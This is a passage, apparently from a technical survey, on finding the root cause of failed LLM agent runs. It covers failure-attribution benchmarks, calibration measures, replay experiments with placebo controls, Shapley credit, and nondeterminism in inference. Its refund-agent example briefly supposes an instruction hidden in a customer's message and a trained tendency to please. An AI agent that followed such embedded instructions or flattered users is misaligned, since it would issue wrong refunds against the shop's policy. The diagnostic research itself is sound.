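The correction matters less on Who&When, where always naming the last step is right in 12% of the Magentic-One runs and always naming the first is right in 16% of the CaptainAgent runs. Still, the best method in the original study scored only 8.8% on the Magentic-One runs, below the last-step rule. DeepSeek-R1 with DCFA scored 53.2% on the CaptainAgent runs, more than three times the first-step rule's score, so some methods do extract information from the trace. GPT-5 with DCFA scored 24.1% on the Magentic-One runs, about twice the last-step rule's score,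 but the difference is only seven correct answers.

### Errors inserted on purpose

Researchers can avoid guessing why a run failed by inserting the error themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failed runs built this way from 26 existing benchmarks. The researchers take a successful run, replay it exactly up to a chosen step and insert an error there. They keep the result only if the run now fails, according to *ReCast* (2026), which trains a diagnosing program on the text-only runs. There are 18 kinds of error, including faults in perception, planning and coordination between agents.

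These labels are much better evidence of cause than a reader's opinion, but some can still be wrong by chance. If an inserted error is harmless but the agent fails one time in five from that point anyway, a filter that uses only one continuation would keep a fifth of such runs and label the harmless error as decisive. Continuing the run several times without the error would show how often this happens.

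The runs are also simpler than many real failures. They average 7.5 steps, and the judge has to find the one error that the researchers inserted. Natural failures often involve several errors. Naagarajan and Streif counted the errors that annotators had marked in 143 traces from TRAIL, a benchmark of agents doing research and repairing software. Four out of five traces had more than one error, and the average was four per trace.

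### Records too long for one reading

The 50 long runs that Raj and colleagues collected are closer to what a developer might face. Their method, Continual Search, raised Opus 4.8's score on these runs from 0.471 to 0.608. Their comparison with simply asking the judge to reconsider was well controlled, because both conversations began with the same first diagnosis and differed only in the later instructions. By the fourth round, the judge had opened 98.5% of the relevant kinds of file under Continual Search and 75.6% when it was only asked to reconsider.

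The extra files changed the diagnosis in one run, where an agent had to schedule an event, email a friend about it and reschedule if the friend could not come. The judge first blamed the agent for giving up after waiting about three seconds for a reply. The judge then opened a configuration file and the console log, found that the agent had waited the full 180 seconds of simulated time and that the test environment had never delivered a reply, and correctly blamed the environment. Across the 50 runs, Opus 4.8 spotted 5% of the faults in the benchmarks themselves on its first attempt and 50% after one more round.

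The advantage of Continual Search depends on the model. GPT-5.5 improved from 0.356 to 0.569 with Continual Search on the same 50 runs, but it improved exactly as much when the researchers only asked it to reconsider. Fifty runs is also a small test. The results with Opus 4.8 are more convincing. Raj and colleagues repeated the comparison four times on 148 TRAIL traces, and Continual Search scored 0.02 to 0.06 higher each time.

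On TRAIL, taking a vote among several judges worked less well than using a single diagnosis. A majority vote among four independent diagnoses by Opus 4.8 scored 0.430, while a single diagnosis scored 0.482 and cost about a quarter as much. A panel of four different models scored 0.431. If the judges all stop at the same plausible explanation, they will agree on it without having read the evidence against it, so the share of judges that agree is a poor measure of confidence in the cause.

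On Who&When's short runs, where the judge had little left to read, Continual Search lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.516 to 0.437.

Raj and colleagues add that many of the agents run on proprietary models whose reasoning is hidden. The true cause may lie in that reasoning and become visible only at a later step, so they describe their results as finding the root cause within the observable record. If the refund agent decided early in its hidden reasoning that the order was 15 days old, even a judge that opened every file in the shop's record would probably blame a later step.

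### What calibration measures

A judge is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the diagnoses it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, an analyst sorts the diagnoses into groups by stated confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share that were right:

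$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{share right}_m - \text{average confidence}_m\,\bigr|,$$

where $n_m$ is the number of diagnoses in group $m$ and $n$ is the total. Suppose a judge diagnoses ten failed refunds.

| Stated confidence | Diagnoses | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Each group contains half of the cases, so

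$$\text{ECE} = 0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.20.$$

On average, the stated confidence was off by 20 percentage points. Ten cases are far too few for a real test of calibration. With five diagnoses in a group, the share that are correct can only be a multiple of 0.2, so even a well-calibrated judge that states 0.9 will show a gap of at least 0.1.

A judge can have a low calibration error and still not help an engineer choose which diagnoses to trust. Suppose a second judge gives the same ten diagnoses but states a confidence of 0.5 for each. Five of the ten are right, so its calibration error is zero, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the right diagnoses from the wrong ones. AUROC measures how well stated confidence makes this distinction. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct diagnosis has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting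 as half. The first judge's AUROC is 0.6 and the second's is 0.5, the same as guessing.

### Asking first whether the evidence is enough

A judge model's confidence may be uninformative when the record omits the information that determines success. Naagarajan and Streif asked Mistral-Small-24B whether each SILENT-Bench run had succeeded, and it called 99% of them failures. They ranked the runs by the probability the model assigned to that verdict. The AUROC was 0.433, with an uncertainty range from 0.358 to 0.501, so the ranking was no better than guessing. Success depended on the final state of the database, and successful and failed conversations could end with the same polite handover.

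*PACE-LM* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to attach reliable confidence to automated diagnoses, and it treated the adequacy of the evidence as a separate question. Language models proposed root causes for recorded incidents in cloud services, and the best model, GPT-4, was right 43% of the time. A wrong proposal could look convincing. In one incident, machines became unreachable after an operating system upgrade. The model blamed outdated firmware, but engineers had traced the problem to how the operating system assigned processors to groups.

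PACE-LM needs only the text of the proposed cause, so it can assess a diagnosis from any model. It retrieves an average of about 15 similar past incidents with their recorded causes, and then GPT-4 answers two questions.

The first score estimates whether there is enough evidence to judge the proposed cause. GPT-4 reads the new incident and the past ones, but not the proposed cause. It writes several short analyses of whether the past incidents help explain the new one, then answers yes or no several times for each analysis. The score is the share of yes answers.

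The second question is how good the diagnosis is. To answer it, GPT-4 also reads the proposed cause and considers whether it contains false information, whether the past incidents support it, and whether it is detailed enough to guide an engineer. GPT-4 again writes several analyses and rates each one several times, and the software averages the ratings.

Because neither score is a probability, the researchers used 2,000 incidents with known outcomes to choose the method of converting the two scores into confidence levels with the lowest calibration error. A final confidence of 0.8 therefore reflects how often diagnoses with similar scores were correct. They tested this method on 3,000 other incidents, with five combinations of diagnosing model and background material.

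| Version | Calibration error |
|---|---|
| Both questions, fitted to past outcomes | 0.053 to 0.084 |
| Both questions, not fitted | 0.112 to 0.176 |
| Second question only, fitted | 0.156 to 0.219 |
| Second question only, not fitted | 0.261 to 0.459 |

The first question helped because GPT-4's ratings were less reliable when the past incidents were uninformative. In those cases, GPT-4 tended to rate wrong causes too high and correct ones too low.

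The final confidence also separated good diagnoses from bad ones. Human reviewers rated 86% of the GPT-4 diagnoses with a stated confidence of 80% to 100% as clearly or very similar to the recorded cause. This is about twice GPT-4's overall rate of correct diagnoses.

PACE-LM's first question is still a good one, even though GPT-4 is an old model. But it is narrower than the question an incident investigator has to ask, which is whether the record contains enough evidence to distinguish between rival causes. Many similar incidents could be on file while the current trace lacks the one field that would distinguish a faulty search from a faulty summary. The first score would then be high even though the cause could not be identified.

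### Calibrated to what?

PACE-LM's low calibration error depends on what counts as a correct diagnosis. Having people check thousands of diagnoses was impractical, so Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how similar each one was to the cause that engineers had recorded. They chose the similarity cut-off for "correct" that best matched human ratings. A confidence of 0.8 therefore means an 80% chance that the diagnosis resembles the recorded cause. If the engineers recorded the wrong cause, a diagnosis that repeats their mistake counts as correct.

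The same is true of scores on Who&When. *CatchBench* (2026), which uses Who&When's labels, describes its score for finding the faulty step as agreement with the human annotation and notes that a run may contain other poor steps. Such agreement is evidence about the cause only to the extent that the annotators were right.

Annotators often agree, especially on shorter runs. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.91 for the critical step in 400 customer-service runs averaging 29 steps, and 0.67 in 86 programming runs averaging 120 steps. High agreement shows that people apply the labelling rules consistently. Annotators told to mark the point where the agent gave up would agree closely even if an earlier decision had made it give up.

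Some of Who&When's labels look doubtful as accounts of what caused the failure. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) searched the raw text of all 184 runs for *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. They found that 26 of Magentic-One's 58 runs crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, the agent that directs the others. In 25 of these runs, the experiment's script then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The human annotators blamed the orchestrator in four of the 25 and another agent, usually the one that browses the web, in the other 21.

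These 21 labels may be correct, since some runs might have finished before the filter rejected anything if the web-browsing agent had found the answer sooner. But a label that names only an agent and a step can't record the filter, which an engineer would want to know about first. Scoring judges against these labels would penalize those that correctly identified the crash as the cause and reward those that had learned to blame the web-browsing agent.

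The same team had Claude read 88 Who&When runs in full and mark the earliest fault that led to the failure. Claude chose the same step as the human label in 40 runs, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. When it chose an earlier step, the original plan or list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the agents merely acted on it at the labelled step. If correcting the plan would have saved the run, the plan is the decisive step and the label comes too late, but nobody reran the agents to find out. The team checked the 11 later choices by hand. In most of them, the labelled step was a real mistake that the agents later repaired, and a different fault led to the failure.

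The refund log from earlier shows that a judge can match annotators' labels and still misjudge causation. In 200 cases the agent retrieved the outdated policy and issued a mistaken refund. Each of those traces contains a 60-day limit instead of the correct 30-day one, so annotators could reasonably label the search as the cause in all 200. A judge that blamed the search every time with a confidence of 0.95 would match every label and have a calibration error of 0.05. But the experiment with the current policy was compatible with a probability of necessity of 0.25. If that is the true figure, 150 of the 200 refunds would have been issued anyway, and the judge's confidence is almost four times too high as a measure of how often the outdated policy caused the refund.

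More generally, suppose each failure has one true cause. Let $c$ be the chance that a diagnosis matches the label and $q$ the chance that the label is causally right. Without further information, all that follows is

$$c + q - 1 \;\le\; P(\text{diagnosis is causally right}) \;\le\; 1 - |c - q|.$$

If a diagnosis matches the label with probability $c = 0.9$ and the label is causally right with probability $q = 0.7$, the chance that the diagnosis is causally right lies between 60% and 80%. It is 60% if the judge differs from the label only where the label is right, and 80% if it differs only where the label is wrong and finds the true cause each time. Calibration tests estimate $c$, but estimating $q$ requires correcting the labelled step in a sample of runs and checking whether the failure goes away.

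Who&When Pro should have a much higher $q$ than Who&When, because the researchers inserted the error themselves. A judge calibrated on Who&When Pro could still be badly calibrated on a shop's real failures, which may be of other kinds or have several causes. The shop would need to check the judge against some of its own cases.

### What an imperfect score is good for

An engineer rarely needs to know the exact probability of a cause before doing anything. Often the choice is between acting on a diagnosis, gathering more evidence and setting the case aside, and a rough score can help with that choice. Suppose acting on a correct diagnosis saves $b$ hours and acting on a wrong one wastes $w$ hours. If $p$ is the chance that the diagnosis is right, acting saves time on average when

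$$p\,b > (1-p)\,w, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > \frac{w}{b+w}.$$

If a correct diagnosis saves four hours and a wrong one wastes six, the threshold for acting is 0.6. In the ten-case example, if the judge's confidence of 0.9 were accurate, acting would save an average of three hours per case. But only 60% of those diagnoses were right, so acting would save nothing on average. Knowing this, the team can treat the judge's 0.9 as a 0.6 and use such cases to decide where to look further.

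The labels do not have to be perfect for this to work. If a judge's low-confidence diagnoses rarely match what an experienced engineer later concludes, a low score is a good reason to open more files or rerun the agent with one input changed. In PACE-LM's setting, withholding the lowest-confidence diagnoses could keep an engineer from investigating firmware when the fault is elsewhere.

A more cautious judge also withholds some verdicts that the evidence would support, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in Zhu and Pu's test. A team has to decide whether a wrong verdict or a missed one is worse. A wrong label in a private list of bugs does little damage, but wrongly telling a regulator that a supplier's tool caused an incident can do a lot.

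A score that ranks cases fairly well can still produce mostly false alarms when the condition it detects is rare. Naagarajan and Streif built a detector of failed runs with a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of successful ones. If 5% of runs fail, only about a quarter of its alerts are real failures, and if 1% fail, only 6% are. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a score to choose which runs people review first, and leaving the verdict to those people.

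High-confidence diagnoses also need checking, because a calibration test cannot reveal a mistake that judges and annotators share. The refund judge that always blames the search would never send a case for review. The shop could rerun a random sample of those cases with the current policy. If most still ended in a refund, both the labels and the judge's confidence overstated the outdated policy's role.

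## Testing a cause by re-running the agent

Re-running the refund cases with the current policy would be a form of replay, which means restoring a run to an earlier point and continuing it, with or without a change.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should support the claim with an experiment that restores the run partway through and continues it with the same agent, or with a method that such experiments have validated. Few researchers run these experiments. When they had language models sort 41 papers on agent failure in two separate passes, one pass found only one paper that had run such an experiment, and the other found three.

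### Five changes to a recorded run

Shah's Causal Agent Replay is an open-source program for these experiments. It represents a run as a structural causal model, whose variables at each step are the context the agent reads, the action it takes and the tool's result. The user supplies a rule that scores the outcome, for example 1 if a wrong refund went out and 0 if not. The program can change a run in five ways, and after each change the agent makes all its later decisions again.

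| Operation | What changes | Use in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| `do_resample` | The model draws one action again from the same context | Let the agent decide again with nothing altered |
| `do_action` | The investigator chooses the action | Make the agent check the delivery date |
| `do_observation` | The tool's result | Return the current policy |
| `do_context` | The history the agent reads | Put the 30-day rule back in the summary, or delete the suspicious sentence from the customer's message |
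| `do_policy` | The model that takes over from this step | Let the previous version of the model decide |

Together, these operations can provide evidence about all five explanations for the refund, although swapping the model is only a weak test for a trained tendency to please.

Shah's demonstrations use imitation tools, and tools with real side effects are outside the program's scope, so the shop would need a stand-in for its payment tool that records the call without sending money. All the results also depend on whether the restored state matches the original.

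### How sure a few replays can make an investigator

Causal Agent Replay continues each changed run many times and reports the share that fail, with a confidence interval. Suppose the shop swaps in the current policy just before the decision and continues the run 20 times, and 3 of the continuations end in a refund. The observed failure rate is 15%. For a share $\hat p$ of $n$ continuations, the Wilson interval is

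$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. Here it gives $0.206 \pm 0.154$, or about 5% to 36%. The simpler textbook formula, $\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, would give a lower limit of about −1%, which is impossible for a failure rate. With 30 failures in 200 continuations, the Wilson interval narrows to between 11% and 21%.

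The shop also needs to know how often the run fails without the change. Suppose it continues the run another 20 times with the outdated policy still in place, and 18 end in a refund. The interval for that refund rate is 70% to 97%, well above the interval with the change, so the document clearly makes a difference at this point in this run.

Replays can also narrow the probability of necessity, because the two sets of continuations share the same history except for the policy. If the true failure rates were exactly 90% and 15%, the limits would be

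$$\frac{0.90 - 0.15}{0.90} \approx 0.83 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1 - 0.15}{0.90} \approx 0.94.$$

The log combined with the earlier experiment gave a range of 0.25 to 1. The narrower range applies only to runs with this exact history, and with 20 replays of each kind, it also has considerable sampling uncertainty.

### Redrawing one step redraws the rest

To find the step at fault, Causal Agent Replay keeps the recorded actions before a given step, resamples that step and lets the agent continue. It repeats this for every step. The difficulty is that resampling an early step also resamples all the later ones.

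Suppose a new search returns the outdated policy half the time. The agent decides on a refund in 90% of runs when it sees the outdated policy and in 10% when it sees the current one, and it always pays the refund once it has decided to. The recorded run failed, so its failure rate counts as 100%.

| Step redrawn | Wrong refunds | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the order | 50% | 50 points |
| 2. Search for the policy | 50% | 50 points |
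| 3. Decide | 90% | 10 points |
| 4. Call the payment tool | 100% | 0 |

The step that found the order did no harm, but redrawing it has as large an effect as redrawing the search, as in Mahale's four-step chain. To avoid this problem, Mahale reused the original random draws for the later steps. *MAGMA-GEN* (Bernat, Grard and colleagues, 2026) does something similar in a robot simulator, holding disturbances such as failed grasps fixed while comparing different actions. Shah leaves this as a future refinement because random draws are hard to match once two runs have different contexts.

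Shah instead looks for the point of commitment, the latest step whose effect has a confidence interval that excludes zero. This is the last point at which deciding again could still have prevented the failure. In the table, it is the decision.

With only 20 continuations per step, however, the rule would usually pick the search. Shah calculates the interval for the effect by bootstrap, which means repeatedly resampling the observed results. In the simplest version, the interval excludes zero only if at least 4 of the 20 continuations avoid the refund. Redrawing the decision avoids the refund 10% of the time, so this would happen in only about 13% of tests. In nearly all the others, the search would be the latest step with a detectable effect. With 100 continuations per step, the rule would pick the decision about 99% of the time.

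Adding more runs can make the answer worse. Suppose that once in 100 runs, the agent refuses after all at the payment call. A thousand continuations would usually reveal this effect of one percentage point, and an investigator following the rule would wrongly blame the payment call. The investigator can avoid this by deciding in advance how large an effect must be to matter.

The failure rates are more informative than the step the rule picks. The chance of a wrong refund was 50% before the search, 90% after it returned the outdated policy, and 100% after the decision. The search result therefore added 40 percentage points and the decision added 10. Shah's program shows the outcomes for each step next to its verdict, so a developer can make this comparison.

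Some failures can't be traced to a point partway through the run where failure became more likely. *Before the Fall* compares an agent's chance of failing from partway through a run with its chance of failing from the start, in simulated office tasks that include refunds. Of 25 natural failures, 13 had such a point. In 5, the agent was already likely to fail at the start, and in 7 the replays were too unstable to locate one. When the researchers instead disturbed the agent's evidence, memory or tool inputs, the replays were unstable for 23 of 50 failures.

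### Sharing the blame between two steps

Testing steps one at a time also gives misleading results when a failure needs two faults. Suppose the refund goes out only if the summary drops the 30-day rule and the search returns the outdated policy, and each happens 30% of the time when the program redraws that step. Let $v(S)$ be the chance of a wrong refund when the program keeps the steps in the set $S$ as recorded and redraws the others.

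| Steps kept as recorded | Chance of a wrong refund |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Summary only | 0.30 |
| Search only | 0.30 |
| Both | 1 |

The two recorded faults together raised the chance of failure by 0.91. Redrawing the summary also redraws the search that follows, so it has the full effect of 0.91. Redrawing only the search has an effect of 0.70. These effects add up to 1.61, much more than the total increase of 0.91.

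Shapley values avoid this double counting. The program fixes the steps at their recorded actions one after another and credits each with the increase it brings. It then averages the credit over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \text{average over orders of } \bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

where $S$ is the set of steps already fixed when step $i$ has its turn. For the summary this is

$$\phi = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0.30 - 0.09) + (1 - 0.30)\bigr] = 0.455.$$

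The search gets the same credit, and the total is 0.91. Shah tested the method on a synthetic model with this structure and an irrelevant third step. The estimates were 0.44, 0.45 and about 0.

An exact calculation needs every combination of steps, 1,024 for a run of 10 steps and over a billion for 30. Causal Agent Replay therefore samples orderings of the steps at random and stops when it reaches a budget. Some combinations are also artificial. If the program redraws the early steps but keeps the recorded payment call, the agent may pay for an order it never looked up.

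Shapley values do not show which repair would work. If either fault alone were enough to cause a refund, the summary and the search would again get equal credit, 0.245 each, but correcting only one would no longer have prevented the refund. The failure rates in the table above distinguish these cases, so an investigator should look at them as well as the scores.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Shah validated the program on only two synthetic models. *VERSE* (2026), which describes a system for improving the software around an agent, provides some evidence about combined faults in working agents. Its researchers inserted 3,868 single faults into copies of 297 successful runs and replayed them, and 35.7% failed. Faults in tool calls, logic and edits caused failures far more often than faults in the context, which made only 6.7% fail. In 780 tests with two faults at once, 81.0% of runs failed,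 a higher rate than with either fault alone. These tests used only three pairs of faults, which may have been unusually harmful, so the figures don't show how much the faults reinforced each other.

### Runs that recover by luck

If an agent succeeds when re-run with a change, it might have succeeded without the change. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how much outcomes vary between runs. They ran three agent systems on 200 web tasks and collected 536 failures. When they restarted each failed task up to three times without any advice, 6.90% of the failures turned into successes. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once. They set the temperature to zero throughout, which is supposed to remove most of the randomness from a model's choices.

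A rerun can also succeed by luck and hide the original fault. In one task, the agents had to find what percentage of New Year's Eves in Chicago had been snowy over ten years. They never obtained the weather records. In one rerun, they still gave the accepted answer, 30%, while acknowledging that they had relied on general historical patterns. The automatic check counted this as a success.

Luan and colleagues then tried targeted repairs with a program called SymTrace. It restarts the agent system, feeds it the recorded results of its model and tool calls up to a chosen step, and then lets the agents continue live.

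| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Intervene at the last step | 1 | 1.31% |
| Intervene at a random step | 1 | 3.73% |
| Ask the system to reflect on its failed answer | 3 | 4.29% |
| Start afresh without advice | 3 | 6.90% |
| Intervene at a suspicious step, with advice on the symptom | 1 | 20.15% |

The targeted method did much better than the others despite having only one attempt. But it differed from the random interventions in both the choice of step and the advice, and the researchers say they cannot separate the effects of the two. The advice might have helped at other steps too.

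*Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?* (2026) studied models that repair programs using test results. Repairing only the part of the code that the tests pointed to worked less well than writing a fresh attempt.

### Scoring a repair against a placebo

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, subtract this luck from the score. A diagnosing model reads a whole failed run and names one step and one replacement action. The software restores the run to just before that step, carries out the replacement and lets the original agent continue, five times in all. It also makes five placebo replays, which repeat the agent's original action at the same step. The score, called causal repair, is

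$$\frac{\text{successes with the replacement}}{5} - \frac{\text{successes with the original action}}{5}.$$

The tasks take place in a simulated online shop. In some of them, a customer asks for compensation for late deliveries, and the agent has to find the current policy, which appears alongside an outdated one. A program checks the outcome against the exact refunds and emails required, so no judge model affects the score. The software removes or shortens free text in the replacement action so that the diagnosing model cannot use it to send the agent instructions.

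Canale and Soulis used 62 failed runs, averaging 66 steps each. They kept a failure only if the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the same task, and if repeating its original action at an early point in the run led to success at most one time in five. This filter makes the scores less noisy, but it leaves out one-off failures. A failure caused by an unlucky draw, the fourth explanation for the refund, would rarely pass it.

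Of the 13 models tested, Grok 4.7 had the highest score, +51.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 40 to 63. There were 5 failures that no model repaired. By comparison, repeating the agent's original action at a randomly chosen step succeeded 27.7% of the time.

Accounting for the placebo reverses the order of DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 4 Argon. DeepSeek V4 Pro's replacements led to success slightly more often (53.2% against 52.3%), but its score was lower (42.3 against 48.4). DeepSeek V4 Pro more often chose steps from which the agent would have recovered anyway.

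The models' ranking is not reliable. Thirteen models make 78 pairs, and if all the models were equally good, about four pairs would still appear to differ at the usual 5% level. After a standard correction for this, none of the 78 differences was significant. The models may still differ, since Canale and Soulis estimate that reliably detecting a 10-point difference would take about 84 failures. They also ran the Claude models below their highest reasoning setting. Claude Haiku 5.5 came last with 32.3 but scored 47.4 at the highest setting.

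One example of a scored failure is a 44-step run in which the shop's check found that a required email was missing or incomplete.

| Diagnosing model | Step and replacement | Successes with replacement | Successes with original action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 and six others | 43: send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34: look up an order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
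| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42: refund a different amount | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

When the agent repeated its original refund at step 42 and then wrote the email again, it succeeded in three of five replays, so the bad email may have been partly due to chance. Five replays are too few to be sure of this, or even of which repair is best. The Wilson intervals for 5 successes in 5 (57% to 100%) and 1 in 5 (4% to 62%) overlap. Small samples matter less when Canale and Soulis average over 62 failures, but an investigator with one incident needs many more replays of it.

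Agreement among models about which step was faulty is a poor substitute for re-running the agent. In 87% of failures, GPT-6 Astra chose the step that most other models chose. No other model did so as often, yet GPT-6 Astra ranked eighth in repairs.

Canale and Soulis also had models watch runs as they happened, without knowing whether they would fail, and allowed each model to replace one irreversible action. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 30.6 on the 62 failures when watching live, compared with 45.2 when it diagnosed them afterwards. It tended to step in early and make the agent read something, so the agent could still repeat its mistake later.

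### What other methods use for comparison

Several other methods compare a changed run only with the recorded failure, so a lucky recovery can count as evidence for the diagnosis. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, edit the orchestrator's plan or its instructions to another agent, then continue the run three times. They consider a diagnosis validated if at least two of the three continuations succeed. If the unedited run would recover 30% of the time, an edit with no effect would still pass this test about 22% of the time:

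$$3 \times 0.3^2 \times 0.7 + 0.3^3 \approx 0.22.$$

After DoVer's edits, 17.6% of continuations succeeded on two sets of difficult tasks, 27.5% on easier ones and 49.0% on mathematics problems. Without unedited replays for comparison, nobody can tell how many of these successes the edits caused.

DoVer has a useful rule for failed repairs. It counts a diagnosis as refuted only if the agents carried out the edited instruction and made little further progress. In one case, the edit told a web-browsing agent to jump to the end of an article, but the agent had no tool for doing so, so the failure was not evidence for or against the diagnosis. On the two difficult sets, 58% and 67% of the tests were inconclusive. Ma and colleagues later added the missing tool and improved the handling of PDF files, after which DoVer's edits solved three cases that had been inconclusive.

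CausalFlow, the method from Bonagiri and colleagues, has a language model write up to three corrections for each step. The step scores 1 if any correction leads to success and 0 otherwise. The method does not replay the original step. Taking the best of three tries makes a lucky result more likely. If the run had a 10% chance of recovering whatever the correction, a harmless step would score 1 in about 27% of tests. In a run with ten harmless steps, at least one would almost certainly score 1.

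On the two web research benchmarks, CausalFlow uses a language model to predict the result of a correction instead of running the agent again. The model that writes the corrections also receives the correct answer to the task, although its instructions forbid using it directly. CausalFlow repaired 42.7% of 1,299 failures. Without the correct answer, its results fell by 21 percentage points on one of the web benchmarks and by 6 on the other.

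*AgenTracer* (2025) looks for the decisive step in a failed run by replacing the agent's actions with guidance from an oracle, a source of correct actions. It uses this method and inserted faults to label over 2,000 failed runs, then trains a small model on them to diagnose failures. Replacing an action this way closely matches the definition of the decisive step, but the oracle's action can include information the agent never had. If it does, a successful re-run shows that better information would have prevented the failure, which is compatible with many different causes.

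*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction based on the diagnosis, replays the run and uses any change in the outcome to revise the diagnosis. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, it has two controls, a placebo and a correction at the wrong step. The wrong-step control is valuable because a helpful message might make the run succeed wherever it appears. However, the main replays used a temperature of 0 and the controls used 0.2, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the correction.

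| Method | What it changes | What it compares the result with |
|---|---|---|
| Causal Agent Replay | An action, tool result, context or model | The recorded run |
| ReplayRCA | One action | Replays of the original action |
| DoVer | A plan or an instruction | The recorded run |
| REFLECT | Adds a correction | A placebo and corrections at wrong steps |
| AgenTracer | An action, using an oracle | The recorded failure |
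| CausalFlow | One step, with up to three corrections | The recorded failure |
| SymTrace | Adds advice at a suspicious step | Random steps, last steps and fresh starts |

### Repairs that leave the cause in place

Even with a good placebo, a repair can work without touching the original cause. Canale and Soulis give the example of an agent that skips the policy at step 5 and issues a wrong refund at step 40. Making the agent read the policy at step 5 or correcting the amount at step 40 would work and score well, but only the earlier repair addresses the origin of the mistake. Likewise, blocking the payment in the 45-day refund case would work whatever the cause.

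A model can even find a good repair without knowing what the agent got wrong. In 33 of ReplayRCA's failures, some of the information was in images. Two models that could read only text still scored 42.4 and 39.4 on these failures, close to the overall average. Canale and Soulis think this is because a good repair is often to make the agent open an image, and the diagnosing model can propose that without seeing the image.

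Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four kinds of change to an agent's history that can isolate a suspected cause:

- Correct an error in the history, for example by restoring the 30-day rule to the summary.
- Keep the words the same but attribute them to a different source, such as a tool instead of the customer.
- Replace part of the history with neutral text of the same length.
- Insert the suspected fault into a run that did not have it, for example by giving a successful run the outdated policy.

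Replacing the suspicious sentence with neutral text is a useful test of the hidden instruction, because deleting the sentence would also shorten the customer's message, which might itself affect the decision. If the agent stops issuing refunds after this replacement, but not when neutral text replaces a harmless sentence of similar length, the instruction is a much more likely cause. Changing where a statement appears to come from can also have a large effect. In an experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite, models became 23 to 93 percentage points more likely to point out a wrong claim when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or memory instead of their own reasoning.

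The investigator can sometimes stop the re-run early. In *Beyond Skill Evolution*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) edit the context at a single decision and compare only the next actions, because later steps can diverge for unrelated reasons. The shop could sample the refund decision 100 times with the suspicious sentence and 100 times without it, and never call the payment tool. This takes less computation than completing each run, but it would not show whether the agent later corrects a mistake.

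The replay also has to start before the agent decides whether to pay the refund. If the investigator corrects the policy but starts the replay after the payment, the agent will read a 30-day limit next to a completed refund that breaks it. It might apologise or try to recover the money, but neither reaction would show whether the outdated policy caused the payment.

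## Whether a replay restores what mattered

A replay can restore only what somebody recorded. If the failure depended on something unrecorded, the replay omits it, so partial observability limits the experiment too. Suppose the shop's agent normally uses a tool to check the delivery date before paying a refund. On the day of the mistaken refund, the tool timed out and the agent went ahead without the check. When the shop restores the run to a point just before the check, the tool responds promptly and the agent refuses the refund every time. The shop might then attribute the mistake to random sampling, although the cause was a timeout that its replays never reproduced.

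### Why the same prompt gives different answers

Even the model may behave differently in a replay. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same text, but it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes a test in which Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model, answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 responses included 80 distinct ones. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

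The differences begin with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1230 gives 1234, which rounds back to 1230, and adding another 4 gives 1230 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1238, which rounds to 1240. A GPU adds up long lists of numbers to produce each token, and the order of the additions can change the last digits of the result.

The order of the additions depends on the batch size, which is how many requests the server processes together, because the software splits up the additions differently for small and large batches. Thinking Machines Lab rejects the common explanation that the order varies because a GPU's many cores finish at unpredictable times, since repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU gives exactly the same result. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, so other customers' traffic is an input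 to the refund agent's decision, and the shop's logs don't record it.

This input matters mainly when a decision is close. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary on several kinds of GPU and found the variation negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A single changed token can still alter everything after it. In *LLM-42* (2026), Gond, Kamath and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under normal load. The two versions of an answer typically matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, another usually followed almost immediately.

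Final answers can change too. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on a server and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems, or 2.5%. If each step of a 30-step agent run had the same chance of changing, about half of all runs would change in at least one step.

### What identical answers cost

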